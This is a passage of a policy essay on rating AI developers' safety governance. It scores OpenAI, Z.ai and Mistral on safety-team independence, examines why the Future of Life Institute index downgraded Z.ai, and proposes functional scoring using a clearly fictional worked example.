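Several small developers could instead share an audit body, as boiler owners in Mannheim, Germany, did in 1866. After an explosion at a local brewery, they founded an association whose engineers inspected members' boilers, and it became one of the forerunners of today's TÜV inspection companies. China's ethics rules also let an organisation that lacks a suitable committee use another organisation's. A shared AI auditor could employ specialists whom no member could afford alone, and losing one client would not ruin it.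 It would need strict confidentiality because its members compete, and its rules should stop them from dismissing an auditor over an unwelcome finding.

A substitute for an internal safety team should earn the same credit if it does equally well on the five observations. At a very small company, an outside reviewer with a long contract may score higher than an employee who works closely with the chief executive. Mistral has hundreds of staff, so its size no longer justifies having neither an internal team nor a substitute.

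### Scoring OpenAI, Z.ai and Mistral

A simple score gives one point for each observation that meets the standard in the table, half a point for a partial match and nothing for a clear failure. If any answers are unknown, the score is a range.

| Observation | Standard for a full point | OpenAI | Z.ai | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | Someone independent of management must agree | No: the leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group every year | Unknown | Unknown |
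| Reporting line | Direct access to the chief executive or board | Partly: the group advises the chief executive or a designee | Unknown | Unknown |
| Budget | Product managers and executives cannot cut it in response to a finding | No: the leadership sets it | Unknown | Unknown |
| Power to block | A refusal stops the release | Partly: safety staff share a power to pause training and tests | Partly: the ethics committee reviews models for approval, mainly on content | Unknown |
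| Overruling and record | Only the board can overrule, with written reasons | Partly: the leadership can overrule, but the group's reasoning is on file | Unknown | Unknown |
| Total out of 5 | | 1.5 | 0.5 to 4.5 | 0 to 5 |

OpenAI's score gives no credit for the new veto over training runs because a rater should wait until it is in force. The total is low partly because OpenAI published the rules that lowered it. Z.ai and Mistral could turn out to be better or worse, so a rater should not treat the top of their ranges as an achievement or the bottom as proof that their safety staff have no independence.

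The new version of the Preparedness Framework would change OpenAI's score more than any other document. If it required the board's safety committee to approve changes in the Safety Advisory Group's membership, OpenAI would gain a point. If the board alone could overrule the group, and had to give written reasons, OpenAI would gain another half-point and reach 3. Making the group's refusals binding on the leadership would raise the score to 3.5.

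Z.ai should publish the rules of its ethics committee, which the ESG report calls the Science and Technology Ethics Review Management System. The rules should explain how the company chooses members, what counts as a refusal and whether the chief executive can reverse one. Z.ai could overtake OpenAI on this item if the rules also required every review to cover dangerous capabilities. If they let the chief executive replace members at will and ignore the committee's decisions, Z.ai's score would stay near the bottom of its range.

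The most useful document Mistral could publish would be the safety framework it promised in Seoul, which the EU's code of practice also requires. Even a short public version could name the person who assesses serious risks, that person's manager and whoever can stop a release. If one founder held all three roles, a rater could replace most of the unknowns with a low score.

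## Combining the judgements into a grade

After scoring a company's board, mission lock, reporting channels and safety team, a rater has to combine those scores into one grade. Two raters with the same evidence can reach different grades at this stage, and a company's grade can change between editions even when nothing about the company has changed.

### How the index turns evidence into a letter

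Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute grade only the domains that match their expertise, weigh the indicators as they see fit, and give each company one letter grade per domain. The institute converts the letters into numbers on the American university scale, where an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus or minus raises or lowers the number by about 0.3. The institute then averages the reviewers' numbers and converts the result back into a letter.

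The overall grade is based on the average of the six domain scores, so governance counts for a sixth of it. The published scores suggest that this average is rounded down to the nearest letter grade. In December 2025, an average of 1.28 became a D and one of 1.34 became a D+. Any average below 0.7 is an F.

Averaging reviewers' grades can hide their disagreement. Suppose one reviewer cares most about legal structure and gives a company an A-, while another cares most about its treatment of whistleblowers and gives it a D+. The average is 2.5, a C+, which neither reviewer thinks the company deserves.

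An overall score can also make small differences look meaningful. In July 2026, Z.ai's overall score was 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud's was 0.87. If five people graded each domain, one of them could have closed that gap by raising Alibaba Cloud from a D to a D+ in a single domain.

The institute applies one absolute scale to every company, whatever its size or location. This is better than grading companies against each other, which would give an A to the best of a weak group. But reviewers applied the scale to uneven evidence. They had several paragraphs on OpenAI's structure but only the phrase "For-profit company" on DeepSeek's.

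### What notes on Chinese regulation can correct

In the July 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute called its own method "rather Western-centric". It said the index rewarded self-regulation and public disclosure, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that language barriers might have affected its reading of some sources. It responded in December 2025 by adding notes on Chinese regulation to each domain's grading sheet. The notes cover binding laws, local rules, voluntary standards, drafts and policy documents.

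Such notes can help a reviewer interpret evidence correctly. A reviewer who knows only American practice might otherwise take a Chinese company's lack of voluntary pledges as a sign of indifference.

The notes can't supply evidence about a company, though. A reviewer with a perfect summary of Chinese company law would know what powers Z.ai's audit committee must have, but not who sits on it or whether it discusses dangerous models. The governance note is a single sentence about whistleblowing, so it doesn't even cover the committee's legal powers.

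The notes also leave open whether a company should get credit for doing what the law requires. In December 2025 reviewers praised Chinese companies for labelling AI-generated content, which Chinese law requires. In July 2026 the institute faulted the same companies because their ratings mostly reflected regulation. Either view is defensible, but the institute should choose one and tell reviewers before they start.

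### Z.ai's falling governance grade

Z.ai, which the July 2025 edition called Zhipu AI, has received a lower governance grade in each edition since then. The table compares it with five other companies.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | D+ (1.35) | D (1.08) | F |
| DeepSeek | D+ (1.35) | D (1.14) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | D+ (1.34) | D- |
| Google DeepMind | D (1.00) | C- (1.80) | C- |
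| Meta | D- (0.85) | D (1.28) | D+ |
| Anthropic | A- (3.70) | B- (2.82) | B |

Z.ai listed its shares in January 2026 and then had to disclose far more about its board. Oddly, the July 2026 grading sheets don't mention the listing. They still describe Z.ai as a for-profit company with no public whistleblowing policy, as the December 2025 sheets did.

The fall from D+ to D probably has little to do with Z.ai. In July 2025 the governance domain included lobbying on AI safety laws, which reviewers treated as a significant factor. They marked down Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI for opposing such laws and praised Anthropic and xAI for supporting one. The institute found no record of lobbying by Z.ai or DeepSeek, and both ranked above Google DeepMind and Meta.

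By December the institute had moved lobbying to another domain. Governance scores rose for all three companies that had lost marks for lobbying and fell for the two that had gained from it. Anthropic's governance score dropped by 0.88 even though the score for its whistleblowing policy nearly doubled. Z.ai's and DeepSeek's fell by 0.27 and 0.21, as one would expect if a blank record on lobbying had slightly raised their earlier scores.

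The number of reviewers may also matter. All seven governance scores in July 2025 are multiples of 0.05, which is what two reviewers' grades would produce, although a larger group could produce the same pattern by chance. Z.ai's D+ may therefore reflect as few as two opinions. In December the institute required at least three reviewers for each domain.

There are four plausible explanations for the later fall to an F.

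The institute overlooked Z.ai's disclosures. This may explain why Z.ai's grade didn't recover, but it can't explain why the grade fell, because reviewers had no such disclosures in December either. Counting Z.ai's reporting channel would raise its policy score only from 0 to about 0.3 out of 10. Alibaba Cloud got a D- with a score of 0.5 and a documented case of retaliation, so a D- for Z.ai would have been reasonable.

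Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left the panel after December, and Robert Trager joined it. All eight governance scores in December are multiples of 0.02, which suggests that five people graded the domain. If five people graded it again, two of them giving Z.ai an F instead of a D would have been enough to lower its average from 1.08 to 0.68 and its grade to an F.

Reviewers seem to have become less willing to give a D to a company they knew almost nothing about. DeepSeek also fell from a D to an F, although it didn't list its shares and its entries were just as empty in both editions. Alibaba Cloud's grade fell by two steps although its policy score stayed the same. Anthropic published its policy, Meta disclosed more about its own, and both companies' grades rose.

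Z.ai's filings describe independent directors, an audit committee and a channel for reporting corruption, but none of these has a stated role in overseeing dangerous capabilities. So a reviewer could have read the filings in full and still concluded that Z.ai had no credible system of accountability for AI safety.

A change of reviewers and stricter judgement are the explanations that best fit the evidence, but outsiders can't tell which applies because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. It also stopped publishing numerical domain scores in July 2026, so readers can't tell whether Z.ai narrowly missed a D- or got an F from every reviewer. The three grades don't show that Z.ai's governance got worse.

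The institute could prevent this confusion by asking each new panel to regrade a few sheets from the previous edition without seeing the old grades. If the new panel gave DeepSeek's December sheet an F, readers would know that the grade had changed because of the graders rather than the company.

### Lessons from scoring shareholder rights

Economists met similar problems when they tried to score countries' company laws. Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues (1998), in *Law and Finance*, scored 49 countries on how well the law protected shareholders against directors. A country got one point for each of six rules:

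- Shareholders can vote by post.
- They don't have to deposit their shares before a meeting.
- Minority shareholders can elect directors through cumulative or proportional voting.
- Minorities have a legal remedy against oppression.
- Existing shareholders have first refusal on new shares.
- Holders of 10% of the shares, or less, can call a special meeting.

Countries with English-style common law averaged 4 points, those with French-style civil law averaged 2.33, and Germany scored 1. More than a hundred later articles used the index, many of them to argue that common law produces stronger stock markets.

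In *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited*, Holger Spamann (2010) rescored the same rules with the help of local lawyers and corrected the scores of 33 of the 46 countries he examined. The correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.53, which means the original scores accounted for about 28% of the variation in the corrected ones. With the corrected scores, common-law countries no longer had a significant advantage, and the index no longer predicted the size of stock markets.

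This should worry anyone who rates AI developers from a distance, because their task is harder than the one La Porta and colleagues had, which was to score published laws on six fairly simple questions. Raters of AI developers ask vaguer questions about arrangements that are often private, and some of the best evidence is in Chinese or French.

Ambiguous questions caused some of the trouble, because the original definitions didn't always make clear whether a rule counted if companies could opt out of it. La Porta and three co-authors later tried another approach in *The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing* (Djankov and colleagues, 2008). They described an imaginary deal to lawyers in 72 countries, in which a man who controls two companies wants one to buy trucks from the other at a price that suits him. The lawyers explained who would have to approve the deal, what he would have to disclose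 and how other shareholders could challenge it.

That is functional scoring, because each lawyer could mention any local rule that addressed the problem. Common-law countries still scored higher, so a fairer method doesn't always remove a difference between legal systems. A rater of AI developers could do the same by asking every company what would happen if a model failed a safety test three days before its release.

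Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani (2009) argue in *The Elusive Quest for Global Governance Standards* that no single standard can suit companies both with and without a controlling shareholder. If nobody controls a company, the main danger is that its managers become impossible to remove, so defences against takeovers matter a great deal. If a shareholder does control it, nobody can take it over without that shareholder's consent, so those defences hardly matter. The main danger is instead that the controller exploits the other shareholders, and independent directors may do little to protect them if the controller elects the board. Bebchuk and Hamdani would therefore score the two kinds of company separately.

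At an AI developer with scattered shareholders, a rater should ask whether impatient investors could remove directors who delay a model. At Meta or SpaceX, the rater should ask whether anyone could stop the controlling shareholder from releasing one. A single checklist of board arrangements would treat these very different risks as the same. Raters could still use a common question for all companies, such as who can stop a dangerous release, and answer it with different evidence for each kind of company.

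Research on commercial ratings suggests that raters should concentrate more on what they measure and how they measure it than on weights. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon studied why six agencies disagreed about companies' environmental, social and governance performance. Differences in how the agencies measured the same thing accounted for 56% of the disagreement, differences in what they chose to cover for 38%, and differences in weights for only 6%. The safety index may be different, since its reviewers choose their own weights, but fixing the weights alone would probably not make its grades reliable.

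### A worked example with invented scores

The following companies and scores are fictional. They show how the choice between literal and functional scoring can affect a ranking, and do not represent typical companies in any country. Each company gets 0 to 4 points for each of four functions, and all four count equally.

**The Chinese firm** has no board committee on AI risk, but its articles require the audit committee to see safety results and approve every major release. Its founder could delete the company's stated purpose at any time. It has published a short policy on reporting corruption, and its employment contracts protect anyone who reports a dangerous model to a director. The chief executive appoints the head of its small safety team and can overrule them.

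**The European firm** needs its supervisory board's consent to release a model. An independent charity can veto changes to the safety commitment in the firm's articles. The firm's whistleblowing policy is brief, but national law lets a court reinstate anyone dismissed for reporting a danger. The firm employs two safety specialists and pays an outside reviewer who can publish findings but can't stop a release.

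**The conglomerate unit** belongs to a group whose board risk committee has never discussed an AI model. The unit is a public benefit corporation, but its parent can end that status at any time. Its detailed whistleblowing policy covers AI, although some reports go to the executive who approves releases. The unit has a large safety team with a secure budget and direct access to the chief executive.

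In the table, the first number is the literal score and the second is the functional score.

| Function | Chinese firm | European firm | Conglomerate unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board oversight | 0 → 3 | 0 → 3 | 4 → 1 |
| Mission lock | 0 → 0 | 0 → 3 | 3 → 1 |
| Whistleblower protection | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 4 → 3 |
| Safety-team independence | 1 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 3 → 3 |
| Average | 0.5 → 1.5 | 0.75 → 2.75 | 3.5 → 2.0 |
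| Grade | F → D+ | D- → B- | B+ → C |
| Rank | Third → third | Second → first | First → second |

The conglomerate unit ranks above the European firm under literal scoring because it has everything the items name. The order reverses when the items are scored by function, because the unit's risk committee and PBC status do very little, while the European firm has working substitutes for both.

The Chinese firm's score triples under functional scoring, but it still ranks last. It gets credit for its audit committee but none for a mission lock, which it doesn't have. The unit leads on safety-team independence under both methods.

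Some of these results depend on the weights. If board oversight counted for half the grade and the other three functions shared the rest, the Chinese firm would score 2.0 under functional scoring and the unit about 1.7, so they would swap places. The European firm would still be first, at about 2.8. A rater could therefore be confident about first place but should describe the order of the other two as uncertain.

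### How each method goes wrong

In this example, literal scoring gives the European firm no credit for a board that can block a release, and gives the unit full marks for a committee that has never discussed a model. The second mistake is more dangerous because it leads the public to believe the unit has oversight that it lacks.

One weakness of functional scoring is that it can reward bodies whose power exists only on paper. Suppose the Chinese firm's chief executive can replace the audit committee whenever it refuses consent. The firm's score for board oversight should then be about 1, and its average would fall from 1.5 to 1.0. A rater who read the articles but didn't check who appoints the committee would miss this.

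Functional scoring is also open to gaming. A company that knows a rater will accept substitutes can quickly give an existing committee an impressive new mandate. A company can game literal scoring just as easily by creating a committee with the right name, but functional scoring gives companies more to argue about, which favours those with large legal departments. The five tests for a proposed equivalent help here, especially the test for evidence that somebody has used the power.

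The third weakness is that raters may excuse poor protection as local custom. For example, if Chinese engineers risk prison for going to the foreign press, that matters when the regulator ignores their concerns, even if engineers there normally go to the regulator. The score should describe the protection staff actually have, even when the law is to blame for the lack of it. A separate note can explain how much of the problem the company could have fixed, for example through its employment contracts.

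### Safeguards against both errors

Each company should be scored by two people, a lawyer from its home country and an outsider. The lawyer is more likely to recognise a substitute, and the outsider is more likely to question one that local lawyers take for granted. They should record their scores before discussing them and publish how often they agreed.

Simple percentage agreement can mislead when most scores are zero. Suppose two scorers each give credit on 4 of 20 items and agree on 16 items, or 80%. If they had each given four credits at random, they would still agree on 68% of items on average. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here that is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Perfect agreement would give 1, so these scorers need clearer instructions.

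Somebody should read the filings in their original language, because English summaries often leave out important details, such as whether a committee "reviews" or "approves" a release. The search should cover the stock exchange's website and the latest annual report for a listed company, and the company register for a private one.

"Not found" and "absent" should be separate scores. A 0 from the Future of Life Institute on a whistleblowing item can mean either. A rater should write "absent" only when a document or the company shows that an arrangement doesn't exist.

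This distinction could reward secrecy if raters left unknown items out of the average. They can avoid that by sending each company a list of its unknowns and giving it 30 days to reply. If the company doesn't reply, the published grade should use the lowest plausible score, with a label so readers can tell whether an F reflects bad governance or missing evidence.

**Each grade should come with a range.** If the rater of the fictional Chinese firm can't find out who appoints its audit committee, the firm's score should be 1.0 to 1.5. The unit, at 2.0, would still rank above the firm, so the missing fact wouldn't affect the order. When two companies' ranges overlap, the rater shouldn't rank one above the other. For a panel, the range could be the reviewers' highest and lowest grades, without their names.

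**Raters should publish the literal and functional scores side by side.** Readers can use the gap between them to decide what to examine. The European firm gains 2 points under functional scoring, so a sceptic should check its substitutes. The unit loses 1.5 points, so its investors should ask what its risk committee does. Publishing both also lets readers who distrust the rater's judgement use the literal score.

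These safeguards cost money. Rating nine companies would require lawyers from at least three countries, and a panel of unpaid professors can't read hundreds of pages of filings. A rater with a small budget could reserve the full procedure for cases where the two scores differ by at least a whole letter.

### The case for one strict standard

Some people will object to this accommodation because the risks of AI cross borders. If a company in Beijing or Paris publishes the weights of a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, people in every country are in danger, even if the company's governance was normal for its home country. On this view, a rater should set one demanding standard and fail every company that falls short, whatever the reason.

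The argument is right that a company shouldn't get extra points because its country has weak whistleblower laws or because its rivals at home are worse, but it doesn't justify requiring the same legal forms everywhere. A rater can require every developer to have somebody independent of management who sees the test results and can stop a release. A German supervisory board, a committee in Delaware and a Chinese audit committee could all meet that requirement, but none would if the chief executive could overrule it.

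The European Union's aviation safety agency already works this way. It publishes accepted methods of complying with its rules, and an airline can use another method if it first shows that the method meets the same requirements. AI developers should also have to prove that an alternative is adequate before they rely on it.

A few items should still require a specific form because the form itself serves the item's purpose. Outsiders can't read an unpublished whistleblowing policy, so nothing can substitute for publication on an item about transparency. A seven-day deadline for acknowledging a report is equally easy to apply in any country. For most other governance items, a strict functional standard would be harder to meet than a list of legal forms, as the conglomerate unit's fall from a B+ to a C illustrates.
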